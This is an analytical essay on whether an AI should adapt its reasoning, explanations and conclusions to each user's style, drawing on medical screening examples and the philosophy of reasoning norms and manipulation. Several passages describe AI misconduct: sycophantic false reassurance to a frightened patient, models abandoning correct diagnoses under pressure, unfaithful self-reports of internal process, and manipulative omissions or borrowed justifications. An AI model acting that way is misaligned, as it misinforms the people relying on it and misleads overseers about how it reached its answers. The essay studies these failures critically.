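# Whose reasoning style an AI should match when its users think differently

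## What an AI could match in a user's reasoning

Training, profession and culture shape how people reason. Given the same facts, an engineer may look for a rule that covers them, a lawyer may look for a similar earlier case, and a grandparent may weigh everything known about the one child concerned. AI systems built on language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it, now answer questions from all of these people. The systems can also adapt an answer or explanation to fit a particular user, which is also called tailoring or personalisation.

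Whether an AI should adapt to the way its user reasons depends largely on what "adapt" covers. An AI adapts when it replaces a Latin term with a plain one, and also when it tells a worried user a comforting falsehood. Few people would object to the first or defend the second, but many changes lie between them, and sorting those requires some vocabulary.

### Styles and norms

A reasoning style is a habitual way of getting from information to a conclusion, such as applying rules, comparing cases or weighing context. A reasoning norm is a standard by which a person or group judges reasoning good or bad. A person's style can conflict with their own norms. For example, a man who buys a car on impulse may believe that nobody should buy a car that way.

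In *Cognitive pluralism*, the philosopher Stephen Stich distinguishes two claims. Descriptive cognitive pluralism holds that different people, or people in different cultures, form and revise their beliefs in significantly different ways. Normative cognitive pluralism holds that several very different systems of reasoning may be equally good. The normative claim does not follow from the descriptive one. Stich points to social scientists who thought they had found odd patterns of reasoning in other societies and concluded that those patterns were substandard. He also says that most philosophers think there is only one good way to reason, or at most a small cluster of similar ways. So evidence that users reason differently does not by itself show that an AI should match their reasoning.

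Psychologists can measure style and norm separately. In *Decision-making preferences for intuition, deliberation, friends or crowds*, Grossmann, Rudnev and colleagues (2025) gave 3,517 adults in 12 countries a set of everyday dilemmas, such as whether a farmer should help a neighbour prepare his field at the expense of his own harvest. Participants chose among gut feeling, private deliberation, friends' advice and the most common advice of strangers. They said which strategy they would use, which was wisest, and which most people in their culture would use. In every society, people most often preferred to rely on themselves, through gut feeling or deliberation, and thought this wisest. But they expected their fellow citizens to follow friends' advice about as often as they relied on themselves. These are stated preferences, so they are weaker evidence about style than records of actual decisions.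 They still suggest that a system could misjudge users if it guesses their habits from their culture's reputation, since participants' expectations of their compatriots did not match what those compatriots reported.

The standard people use to judge reasoning also depends on the problem. Grossmann, Kachhiyapatel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good*, found that lay people recognise two standards of sound judgment. For well-defined problems they favour "rational" judgment, which follows rules and seeks the best payoff. For ill-defined ones they favour "reasonable" judgment, which considers context and other people. Economists have mostly built on the rational standard, while lawyers often ask what a "reasonable person" would have done. Oktar and Lombrozo, in *You Should Really Think This Through*, suggest that people have commitments about how a decision should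 be made, which help explain why they sometimes forgo deliberation, as when choosing a romantic partner. Buchtel, in *Rule-based vs. intuitive reasoning*, found East Asians more likely than Westerners to approve of an intuitive decision-maker. A user may therefore want one standard for a drug dose and another for a family quarrel, and an AI that has learned only that the user is analytical could easily apply the wrong one.

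### One test result, two listeners

Suppose 1,000 people take a screening test for a disease that 1% of them have. The test catches 90% of the people who are ill and wrongly flags 9% of those who are healthy. How likely is it that someone who tests positive is ill? *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* (Feufel, Keller and colleagues, 2023) uses these numbers for breast cancer screening and calculates the answer in two ways.

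A clinician might receive the calculation by Bayes' rule, the formula for combining how common a disease is with how often the test is right and wrong:

chance of illness after a positive result = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 9%

A patient might receive the numbers as counts of people. Of 1,000 people, 10 are ill, and the test catches 9 of them. It also wrongly flags about 89 of the 990 who are healthy. So about 98 people test positive, of whom 9 are ill, or roughly 9 in every 100.

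The count and the formula use the same arithmetic. The count is easier to follow because its numbers already include the rarity of the disease (10 people with it and 990 without), whereas a reader of the formula has to multiply it in.

Doctors often expect a far higher figure. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* cites a study in which 79% of 160 gynaecologists failed to solve a breast cancer problem of this kind. The two most prominent errors, which are closely connected, are mistaking the test's hit rate (here 90%) for the chance that a flagged person is ill, and giving too little weight to how rare the disease is.

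### The five levels

An AI could fit its answer to the user at any of five levels.

| Level of matching | What changes with the user | In the screening example |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Vocabulary and tone | "Positive predictive value" or "the chance that you are ill" |
| Form of explanation | How the explanation runs | Bayes' rule or a count of 1,000 people |
| Reasons cited | The considerations offered in support | Avoiding needless treatment or sparing the family months of doubt, as grounds for a second test |
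| Decision process | How the system itself arrives at its output | A full calculation or the user's own rule of thumb |
| Conclusion | The answer or recommendation | "About 9%" or "almost certainly nothing" |

Changes of wording and form don't change the 9%, but they can affect whether people understand it. Feufel and colleagues gave 577 medical students two puzzles, one stated in probabilities and one in counts. Before training, 36% solved the probability puzzle and 68% the one in counts. After an hour's lesson on turning probabilities into counts, the figures rose to 64% and 89%. Some of the gap may come from the puzzles' content, which also differed (one concerned men in a choir, the other poisonous mushrooms of three colours). Even so, these future doctors did better with the format that seems made for patients, so a system that sent every clinician the formula would be matching a stereotype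 of the clinician.

Matching the reasons an AI cites is more delicate. Knowing that the chance is 9% is not enough to decide what to do. Suppose the AI recommends a second, more exact test. It might argue to the clinician that most people with a positive result are healthy, so immediate treatment would mostly harm people who don't need it. It might argue to a patient whose first concern is family that the people at home will want to know. Both arguments can be sound, and each listener hears the one that matters to them.

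Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, distinguish decision alignment from reason alignment. An AI has decision alignment when it recommends the option that the user's own values favour, and reason alignment when it justifies its recommendation, whatever that is, with values the user holds. Their examples show that an AI can have either without the other. Suppose someone who cares more about friends than about achievement has to choose between Maya's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. An advisor that recommends the party because being there shows care for Maya matches the user's decision and reasons. One that recommends the party because turning up strengthens one's reputation matches only the decision. One that recommends staying at home, because caring for Maya also means keeping up the friendship without exhausting oneself, matches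 only the reasons.

If one value can support opposite recommendations, a system that can argue from a user's values can make almost any recommendation sound like the user's own idea. Reason alignment is therefore compatible with both good advice and manipulation, though philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation.

### How the system decides, and what it reports

The decision process is the level that users cannot see. A clinician might order a second test whenever the chance of illness exceeds 5%, and never otherwise. A program trained on that clinician's past decisions could predict new ones quite well by adding up weighted scores for age, family history and test result. The clinician never computed such a sum, so similar outputs are poor evidence of a similar process. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) argues that linear models,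 which add up weighted factors, fail to capture threshold rules like this one, and that neural networks may learn such rules but in a form too opaque for anyone to identify them.

Cognitive alignment means that an AI reaches its decisions by a process similar to the one its user follows or would want to follow. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that high-stakes uses often call for it. The words "would want to follow" matter because a tired clinician who forgets how rare a disease is would presumably not want an AI to copy the lapse.

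What the system reports about its process is also distinct from the process itself. A faithful explanation describes what actually produced the output, rather than a plausible story told afterwards. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of an unfaithful one. Researchers looked inside the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table, a stored response to "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When asked how it had found the answer, it described only the method taught in school, adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

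The same could happen with the screening result. A model might produce "about 9%" because the problem is a stock example and the answer was in its training text. Bayes' rule and the count would then both be good reasons to believe the figure, but neither would describe how the model produced it. An explanation can justify an answer and also report how it was reached. Adapting the justification to the user does no harm as long as each version is sound, but adapting the report is riskier. If the system tells a user who prefers rules that it applied a rule, and tells one who prefers precedents that it compared cases, at least one of those reports is probably false. A faithful explanation can still be either short and plain or long and technical, since Barez and colleagues do not require it to include every internal step. They require it to identify the causally important factors and describe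 correctly how they relate.

### Changing the answer

Now suppose the patient is frightened and writes that it must be nothing. An AI could reply that only about 1 person in 100 has this disease, that the patient is almost certainly fine, and that no further test is necessary. That rate is correct for people in general, but this patient's positive result has raised the chance from 1% to 9%. The AI would be changing the conclusion to match the patient's hope.

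This is sycophancy, which means shifting an answer towards what the user believes or wants to hear when the evidence does not warrant it. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a response is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions. The user must give a cue, such as a belief or a hope, the response must shift towards that cue, and the shift must damage what the paper calls epistemic integrity, for instance by dropping a fact, a needed correction or a relevant alternative. A warm tone or a change of style does not count as a shift on its own. The reply to the frightened patient meets all three conditions. Telling the patient that about 89 of every 98 people with this result are healthy, but that a second test should settle the matter, would be almost as comforting and would meet only the first condition.

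Agreement alone is therefore not proof of sycophancy. If the patient asks, "So I'm probably not ill?", the right answer is yes. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) account for this by judging whether the user's claim is valid before asking whether the model should have challenged it. Models do sometimes give in to users' mistaken conclusions. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), simulated patients pressed a mistaken belief on language models over three turns of conversation, and the models switched their leading diagnosis to that belief 23.2% of the time. The rate was 32.1% when the belief was a close rival of the correct diagnosis. In these close-rival cases, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations but adopted the patient's belief in only 15.7%, so much of its switching looks more like a failure to hold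 its answer under pressure than flattery.

At the conclusion level, factual claims need to be separated from recommendations. "You have a 9% chance of being ill" is a claim about the world that doesn't depend on the patient's wishes. "You should have the biopsy" depends partly on how this patient weighs an unpleasant procedure against months of doubt. Two patients with the same 9% chance may reasonably receive different recommendations, and this is an appropriate use of decision alignment.

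How people use an answer is a separate question from whether the system matches their reasoning. Over-reliance means following an AI's advice when it is wrong and the user could have noticed. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that this is a behaviour, whereas trust is a state of mind. A clinician over-relies by accepting an AI's incorrect figure of 90% with the test's error rates at hand, and under-relies by rejecting the correct 9% because it feels too low. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes the desirable middle as being able to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. An explanation in a familiar form could make an error easier to spot or easier to accept. Ibrahim and colleagues worry about the second possibility when an output agrees with what the user already believes.

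### Three candidate answers

One view is that an AI should reason and explain as its user does. Another is that it should reason as the relevant expert does, so that a medical question gets a doctor's reasoning whoever asks it. The third is that it should hold one standard of reasoning for everybody and vary only how it expresses that reasoning.

The screening example shows a problem with the first two. If a user mistakes the 90% hit rate for the chance of illness, an AI that copied the user's decision process would repeat the mistake and make it seem more authoritative. Most of the gynaecologists also got the problem wrong, and an AI that matched their habits would probably have done the same. The case for following experts therefore has to rest on the norms of their profession, which may be stricter than its members' practice.

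A single standard works well in this example because Bayes' rule gives the figure, and the count expresses it for anyone who finds the formula opaque. But the example favors a single standard because it has a correct answer. No formula decides whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children, and somebody must still choose the standard. Stich points out that if another culture's reasoning meets that culture's idea of justification, and ours meets ours, neither fact helps us decide which way of reasoning to use.

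The answer may also differ from level to level. An AI could follow the user in wording and form, follow the user's values in recommending for or against a biopsy, and use Bayes' rule to calculate the 9% regardless of who asks. But the levels constrain one another. If an AI cites the user's reasons while deciding by its own process, it can honestly offer those reasons as arguments for the patient to consider, but not as the basis for its decision.

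## Philosophical arguments over whose standards of reasoning count

Choosing a standard of reasoning for an AI requires some account of what makes one standard better than another. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, nearly always with human reasoners in mind. Their arguments can show that an account contradicts itself, or that it implies that reasoning almost nobody would defend is good. Experiments are needed to find out how much people actually differ.

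### Rules and the inferences people accept

Much of the debate starts from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman's response to a problem of David Hume's. Bread has nourished us until now, but that doesn't guarantee it will nourish us tomorrow, so Hume asked what justifies our belief that it will. In *The New Riddle of Induction*, Goodman thought it was a mistake to ask for a guarantee, and asked instead how people justify a deduction. They show that it follows the rules of logic, and they justify the rules by showing that these fit the deductions people actually make and accept.

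Goodman admitted that justifying rules by inferences and inferences by rules looks circular, but he thought the circle harmless because each can correct the other. People change a rule if it leads to an inference they are unwilling to accept, and they give up an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. For example, the rule that whatever has always happened will go on happening implies that a woman who has woken up every morning for eighty years will never die, so the rule needs amending. Once a person has adjusted general rules and particular judgments until they agree, the two are in what the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Goodman held that this agreement is the only justification either needs, in prediction as much as in logic.

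This makes possible a more respectable version of the proposal that an AI should reason as its user does. The AI could follow the rules that the user would keep after reflection, rather than copy the user's habits, lapses included. Goodman also allowed that there may be alternative sets of equally valid rules, so an AI might use different sets for different users. But he did not specify whom he meant by "we" when he wrote about the inferences that "we" accept.

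### The gambler's fallacy

In *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, the philosopher Stephen Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett (1980) chose the gambler's fallacy as an example of a plainly bad rule that people accept on reflection. The fallacy is the belief that in a fair game an outcome becomes likelier the longer it has failed to appear. Throws of a fair die are independent, so the chance of a six is 1 in 6 on every throw. The fallacy is tempting because it resembles a true claim about the throws as a group, which is that before anyone throws, the chance of at least one six in 21 throws is 1 − (5/6)^21, or about 98%. But after 20 throws without a six, the unlikely part has already happened, and the chance on the next throw is still 1 in 6.

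On Goodman's account, a rule is justified for people if it agrees with the inferences they make and accept on reflection. Many gamblers commit the gambler's fallacy, betting on an outcome because it hasn't come up recently. They would probably also endorse the rule behind these bets if someone put it to them, as some thoughtful people have. Henry Coppée, a professor of philosophy, taught it in an 1874 logic textbook, writing that each time a face of the die fails to appear, "the certainty of its coming draws nearer and nearer". For these people the rule and the practice agree, so their bets are justified on Goodman's account. Stich and Nisbett thought this conclusion absurd and rejected the account.

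Another of their examples is closer to what people ask an AI. Suppose researchers record how many patients recover with and without a treatment.

| | Cured | Not cured |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 581 | 83 |
| Untreated | 287 | 41 |

In both rows 87.5% of patients recovered, so the data provide no evidence that the treatment works. Yet many people shown data like these conclude that it works because so many treated patients recovered, and they endorse the rule behind that inference. An AI that reasoned by such a user's rules would recommend a useless treatment.

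Stich and Nisbett could cite experiments showing that people make these mistakes, but their evidence that people would stand by the faulty rules was weaker, resting partly on anecdote and conjecture. A defender of Goodman can reply that gamblers are not in equilibrium, since a little teaching changes their minds. Stich and Nisbett agreed that it often does. When asked whether earlier throws cause later ones, gamblers usually say no and become ready to drop the fallacy.

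But teaching can also work in the wrong direction. Stich and Nisbett told a few people that a fair coin must come out about even in the long run, so that extra tails have to follow a long run of heads. Some began to doubt their correct view, and the researchers stopped there for moral reasons. (The argument fails because later tosses dilute a run and don't need to cancel it. After 10 heads in a row, an even split of the next 990 tosses gives 505 heads in 1,000, which is 50.5%.)

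So reflection may have no single end point, which is awkward for an AI that tries to follow its user's considered standards. The AI would often ask the questions that prompt this reflection, and if they influence which rules the user ends up endorsing, the AI is deferring partly to itself.

Reflection may also be a poor check on reasoning. Kornblith, in *What Does Logic Have to Do with Justified Belief?*, argues that people cannot directly observe how they formed a belief. When they ask themselves why they hold it, they construct a plausible account and tend to assume they had good reasons. This often makes them more confident, whether or not the reasons were good. A user's own description of how they reason is therefore an unreliable guide for an AI.

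Some philosophers have proposed a stricter test than Goodman's, "wide" reflective equilibrium, in which a person's rules must also agree with their broader theories, for example about language or the mind. Stich (1988), in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, replied that many people are deeply attached to outlandish theories, so this test could approve strange rules. He also argued that it doesn't matter how many gamblers would pass the test, because if someone could reflect carefully and still accept the gambler's fallacy, then surviving reflection cannot be what makes a rule good. This version of the argument does not depend on the thin evidence from 1980.

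### A defence of ordinary reasoners

In *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that psychologists had misread their own results and that experiments could not show ordinary people to be irrational. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, reconstructs the argument as follows. Norms of reasoning ultimately rest on people's intuitions about which inferences are right. A psychologist who describes people's underlying ability to reason starts from the same intuitions and tidies them up in the same way, so the description must match the norms. When people reason badly, they are misapplying a sound ability, much as someone who knows the grammar of a language can still make a slip of the tongue. Linguists call the ability competence and its use performance.

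If Cohen is right, an AI could follow the user's competence and correct only the slips. A tired clinician, for example, would get the answer they would have given when rested. This approach gives everyone the same answer only if everyone has the same competence. Stich pointed out that French, English and Korean speakers differ in linguistic competence, and that Cohen had offered no good reason why reasoning should not vary in the same way. If it does vary, Cohen's method yields several norms and no way of choosing between them. A majority vote wouldn't settle it either, because a majority can share a mistake. Most people expect the children of two very tall parents to be just as tall, on average, as their parents, although such children tend to be closer to average height.

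The comparison between reasoning and language also fails in one respect. Stich observed in 1988 that most people think one language is about as good as another, and that you should speak the one the people around you understand. Few would say the same about reasoning. Someone who moves to a town where everybody believes in the gambler's fallacy should learn the local language but not adopt the fallacy.

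For an AI, wording clearly belongs with language, since an AI that answers in French has not endorsed French over Korean. The form of an explanation often belongs there too, but Stich notes in a footnote that people regard languages as equally good only when they can more or less translate between them. Bayes' rule and the count of 1,000 people meet this condition, since a reader can turn either into the other and still get 9%. The belief that a positive test means certain illness does not translate into either. The comparison therefore supports fitting the wording and form of an answer to the user, but not how the AI reaches it.

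### Deferring to experts

Stich and Nisbett proposed repairing Goodman's account by treating a rule as justified if it captures the reflective practice of the relevant experts, which they called expert reflective equilibrium. The gambler's fallacy is then unjustified, even for a gambler who accepts it on reflection, because experts on inference reject it. The proposal also fits how sensible people behave, since few of us would insist on our own proof of a theorem against the leading mathematicians, or give a child with leukaemia a treatment that medical experts disparage. If this account works, it supports answering medical questions with a doctor's reasoning, whoever asks.

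Stich and Nisbett gave up this version later in the same paper. Someone who says, "I know the authorities reject this principle, but I have thought about it carefully and they are wrong," may be unwise, but they are not contradicting themselves, as they would be if "justified" meant "accepted by the experts". Stich and Nisbett concluded that people who call a rule justified mean that it fits the reflective practice of whichever group they think appropriate. They expected that some disputes about which group to heed could not be resolved rationally, and that the outcome would depend on things like social power.

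Stich still defended the expert version in 1985, as an account of how people judge one another's reasoning, but he turned against it in 1988. He argued that a community of experts could come to endorse absurd rules, perhaps under the influence of an ideology. We could rule this out by counting as experts only people whose inferences are justified, but then we would need to know which inferences are justified before we could identify the experts. Different groups also recognise different authorities. The followers of a charismatic guru may regard him as the expert, but that does not make it rational for them to use his wild rules.

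Coppée shows that the problem is real. A student in 1874 looking for an authority on inference could reasonably have chosen this professor's logic textbook, which taught the gambler's fallacy as sound reasoning. Training does not always prevent such errors today either. Rysiew (2008), in *Rationality Disputes*, reviews an experiment in which people read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who cares about social justice. Among students with no background in statistics, 89% judged it more probable that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Among Stanford graduate students in decision science, 85% made the same mistake.

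Experts in a subject may also be poor at predicting outcomes in it. Bishop and Trout (2005), in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, list ten kinds of case in which simple statistical rules did better than specialists. One rule for telling psychosis from neurosis adds three scores from a personality questionnaire, subtracts two others, and diagnoses psychosis if the total is 45 or more. It was right about 70% of 861 patients, while 29 clinical judges were right between 55% and 67% of the time. The judges with doctorates were no more accurate than the students. In another case, a formula correctly diagnosed 83% of cases of progressive brain dysfunction, while groups of clinicians with the same test data diagnosed at most 63%. When clinicians saw the formula's results first, they still diagnosed at most 75%.

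Telling an AI to reason like an expert doesn't specify which expert. A clinician and a statistician may recommend different methods for the same patient, and a developer needs a reason besides their titles to choose between them. The obvious reason is that one method gets more diagnoses right, but this makes accuracy the standard and expertise only a sign of accuracy.

### Whether a rule can be right for some people only

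Epistemic relativism is the view that no standard of reasoning is correct, and that my rules are justified for me and yours for you. This can seem to follow if nobody can say whose judgment counts. In 1988 Stich declined to take relativism seriously as a defence of the gambler because, he said, he knew of no one who had urged it in print. But his own work on cognitive diversity has kept the issue under discussion. A review of his collected papers in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a continuing debate over whether universal standards of justification can be maintained given such diversity, and cites the philosopher Paul Boghossian's *Fear of Knowledge* (2006) as part of it.

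Boghossian's main argument is that relativists ask people to reason by claims that relativists themselves consider false. Relativists hold that evidence justifies a belief only according to some system of rules, so they reject any claim that a piece of evidence simply justifies a belief. But the rules are claims of the same kind, only more general, such as "if something looks red, that is a reason to believe it is red". If the particular claims are false as they stand, so are the rules, and it is hard to see why anyone should care what follows from them. A relativist can reply that rules are instructions, which are neither true nor false, but this doesn't explain why someone should obey one instruction and not its opposite.

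Boghossian also doubted that people's basic rules of evidence differ as much as they seem to. Cardinal Bellarmine put Scripture above Galileo's astronomy, but he trusted his eyes in daily life and needed them to read Scripture. Boghossian thought the two men shared these rules and disagreed about what anyone could learn about the heavens from Scripture. Similarly, a patient who refuses a drug may understand the trial results as well as the doctor does but distrust the company that ran the trial. An AI can discuss that distrust without adopting a new way of weighing evidence.

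Relativism is also a weaker argument for following the user than it looks. If no standard is better than any other, relativism gives no reason to prefer the user's. A developer might still have the AI follow the user's standard out of respect for people's right to make their own decisions. But that is a moral reason, and it would hold even if one way of reasoning were best for everybody.

### Judging reasoning by its results

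Stich's 1988 attack extended beyond reflective equilibrium to analytic epistemology, his term for deciding which reasoning is good by analysing what words such as "justified" mean. People learn those words from their culture, and other cultures may have different ones. He cites research on the Yoruba of West Africa, whose word *mo* is usually translated as "knowledge" but, according to that research, covers only what a person has witnessed directly, which would exclude most of science. He concludes that whether one's reasoning counts as "justified" in English is of little interest, except to someone who values the approval of their own tradition for its own sake.

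Stich proposed judging reasoning by how well it serves things people care about, such as having true beliefs, being happy, and being able to predict and control nature. He later called this approach pragmatism. *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction* (2017) takes a similar position on logic, arguing that which logic a person ought to follow depends on that person's cognitive aims and limitations.

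Pragmatism lets an AI follow the user's goals without copying the user's methods. An AI that shares the fallacy badly serves a gambler who wants to win money. The frightened patient with the positive screening test is a harder case. If the patient wants peace of mind above everything, false reassurance serves that goal. Most patients presumably care more about staying alive, so a pragmatist would usually recommend the truth. But the AI would have to know how this patient ranks comfort against accuracy before it could say whether "about 9%" was a good answer. Stich was willing to go quite far in this direction, and remarked in a note that he thought it a mistake to value true belief for its own sake.

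Reliabilists, by contrast, judge everyone's reasoning by the same standard, which is whether it tends to produce true beliefs. Bishop and Trout's version, Strategic Reliabilism, adds that excellent reasoners devote their limited effort to methods that work across many situations and to problems that matter. On this view, we can recognise such methods by their consequences, even before we have a complete theory of good reasoning. For example, if a parole board predicted violence from whether a prisoner's shoe size was a whole number, its decisions would in the long run lead to more murders and assaults than a better method would. Bishop and Trout admit that luck can break the link between good reasoning and good outcomes in particular cases.

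Reasoning need not follow the rules of logic or statistics to be reliable. Kornblith points out that if one piece of copper conducts electricity, people conclude that all copper does. A sample of one is far too small by statistical standards, but the conclusion is right because pieces of copper are alike in this respect. People don't conclude from one penny that all the coins in a pocket are pennies. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues call a mental shortcut ecologically rational if it fits the environment in which people use it. Rysiew gives the example of choosing a familiar food over an unfamiliar one, which works because people have mostly learned what is edible. Schurz and Hertwig's *Cognitive Success* likewise defends an account of rationality based on consequences.

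But a shortcut that works in one setting can fail in another. *Reason and Rationality*, by Samuels, Stich and Faucher, describes an experiment about a rule that anyone staying overnight in a mountain hut in the Swiss Alps must bring firewood. Participants chose which of four hikers to check to find out whether someone had broken the rule. When playing a guard looking for cheats, 89% chose correctly, compared with 53% when playing a visitor who wondered whether this was the local custom, although the logic was the same. So people can be good at catching cheats and bad at other problems of the same form. Even if evolution gave people sound methods for the problems hunter-gatherers faced, that is no reason to trust their intuitions about the probability of a single event.

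A reliabilist would let an AI use the user's shortcut, or the expert's, wherever it has a good record, but not elsewhere. This is closest to the proposal of one standard for everybody, but that standard is accuracy, which allows many methods. It also requires outcomes that somebody can check, as with diagnoses and parole decisions. The choice between a promotion and more time with one's children usually has no such outcome, because people disagree about what would count as a success. Bishop and Trout can point to goods that nearly everyone wants, such as health, shelter and loving relationships, but they accept that people can achieve these in very different ways.

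Reliability also does not guarantee that the user understands anything. Philosophers known as internalists hold that a person needs some grasp of the reasons for a belief. Rysiew reports their complaint that without this requirement, we treat people as mere thermometers. A patient who accepts "9%" from an accurate AI without knowing where it came from has a true belief that she can't check or defend. Rysiew notes that several philosophers think internalists and their opponents are talking about different things. Kent Bach, for instance, distinguishes between whether a belief is justified and whether the believer is justified. On that view, an AI could calculate the figure the same way for everyone but still need to explain it differently to different people, because a reason that one person can grasp may be useless to another.

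## Philosophical arguments over when adapting becomes manipulation or sycophancy

An AI that gives everyone the same figure but explains it differently to each person has to choose what each person hears, and those choices can affect what people do. Suppose an AI recommends a biopsy to the patient with the 9% chance of illness. It could adapt what it tells her in any of these ways:

- Dropping jargon: it writes "the chance that you are ill" instead of "positive predictive value".
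- Replacing a statistic with a story: instead of the 9%, it describes a woman with the same result whose biopsy found a cancer early.
- Arguing from the listener's values: it recommends the biopsy because a medical guideline does, but tells a patient devoted to her family that they will want to know.
- Leaving out the strongest counter-evidence: it doesn't mention that this biopsy sometimes causes serious bleeding.
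- Changing the verdict: it tells a frightened patient that she is fine and needs no biopsy.

Most people would accept dropping jargon and reject the false reassurance. Philosophers disagree about the cases in between, partly because they disagree about what manipulation is.

### Accounts of manipulation

One idea is that manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) objects that this definition is too narrow, since the victim of a guilt trip still thinks and decides. But counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would be too broad, since it would include dressing up for a job interview.

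On a looser version, manipulation either bypasses or subverts reason. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, tests this on a doctor whose 90-year-old patient demands a scarce treatment he has already decided not to give her. He tells her that 10% of patients do not survive the treatment, rather than that 90% do, and she turns it down. Both figures are true, and the doctor exploited a bias she already had without doing anything to cloud her thinking. This could still count as subverting her reason, because the wording led her to act against her own priorities, but Gorin has other examples that are harder to explain this way.

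The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery. In his account, beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals. A belief should be true, for instance, and an emotion should suit the situation. Manipulators try to make someone fall short of these ideals, as Iago does when he makes Othello jealous without cause. The ideals are the manipulator's own, so someone who sincerely passes on a falsehood is not manipulating anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nagging and peer pressure don't seem to involve trickery. Noggle has since widened his account to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake, including giving in to pressure against one's better judgment.

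*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The vulnerabilities include both biases that most people share and an individual's particular fears and hopes, so the definition suits worries about personalisation. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, replies that some manipulation is open. In an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She may know exactly what he is doing and still feel guilty enough to cancel the trip.

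Klenk thinks that manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and choose a method without caring whether it will show that person any reasons for it. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk distinguishes them from persuaders by whether they would still have used the method, provided it worked, if it hadn't revealed reasons to the listener. Manipulators would have, but persuaders would have chosen a different one.

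A more practical check is whether the speaker could openly state what they changed for this listener and why. This publicity test resembles Gorin's proposed norm against hiding one's intentions from someone whose interests those intentions affect.

The table applies these ideas to the five cases. A "yes" always counts against the adaptation.

| Adaptation | Subverts reason? | Tricks the listener? | Covertly exploits a weakness? | Indifferent to giving reasons? | Fails the publicity test? |
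|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping jargon | No | No | No | Only if chosen purely for effect | No |
| Replacing a statistic with a story | If it distorts the risk | If the speaker knows it distorts the risk | If it relies on a bias the listener won't notice | If chosen purely for effect | If the speaker couldn't admit why they chose that story |
| Arguing from the listener's values | Not if the argument is sound | If the speaker thinks the reason is a bad one | Disputed | If chosen purely for effect | If the argument fails once the speaker's own grounds are known |
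| Leaving out the strongest counter-evidence | Yes | If deliberate | If deliberate | If done to secure agreement | Yes |
| Changing the verdict | Yes | If the speaker knows better | If deliberate | If done to please | Yes |

### Stories, omissions and verdicts

On the indifference view, even plain wording can be manipulative. In *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, Klenk (2023) imagines an organisation choosing between text and video to explain its algorithm. Choosing video only to win people's favour would be manipulative, but choosing the same video because people learn more from it would not. So nobody can tell from an explanation alone whether it is manipulative in Klenk's sense.

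A story can be as good as a number, but the one about the woman whose biopsy found a cancer describes an unusual case, since about 89 of the 98 people with a positive result are healthy. Her story alone could leave the patient far more afraid than a 9% chance warrants. Adding the 9% would correct much of that excess fear.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the impossibility of avoiding all influence doesn't excuse manipulation. A speaker might defend a manipulative presentation by saying that every presentation influences people somehow. Even a doctor who gives both the survival rate and the death rate has to put one first. In the encyclopedia's analogy, a man on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival is late for the interview.

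Calling an influence manipulative doesn't settle whether it is wrong. Susser and colleagues think that putting healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative but may be justified. Gorin describes a doctor who uses a slanted framing to help a severely depressed patient make the choice the patient would endorse when well. Gorin thinks the doctor manipulates the patient but does nothing wrong.

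Omissions are harder to excuse. Every explanation leaves something out, but the risk of bleeding is the fact most likely to change the patient's mind. Without it, she can reason correctly to a decision she would otherwise reject, and she has no way of noticing the gap. If the AI left it out by mistake while sincerely trying to inform her, on Klenk's view it did not manipulate her, though she is just as badly informed.

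The publicity test also separates the two ways of changing a verdict. An AI could tell a patient that it advised against the biopsy because she said she would rather live with some uncertainty than have the procedure. If it called her healthy because she sounded scared, it couldn't tell her that reason without undoing the reassurance.

### Arguing from values the speaker did not use

The accounts disagree most about an AI that reaches its recommendation for one reason but argues for it with another. Gorin gives the example of Jones, a presidential candidate who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win over religious conservatives. Jones relies on their reason rather than bypassing it, because they have to infer that he is like them and therefore deserves their vote.

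Gorin's harder case is a candidate, Green, who cares only about global warming. On every other issue, she adopts whatever policy is popular and argues for it persuasively. Gorin lets us suppose that these policies are also the right ones. Her voters then reason well from good arguments to a sound conclusion, but he still thinks she manipulated them. If he is right, an AI could have manipulated the patient even if everything it said was true and relevant.

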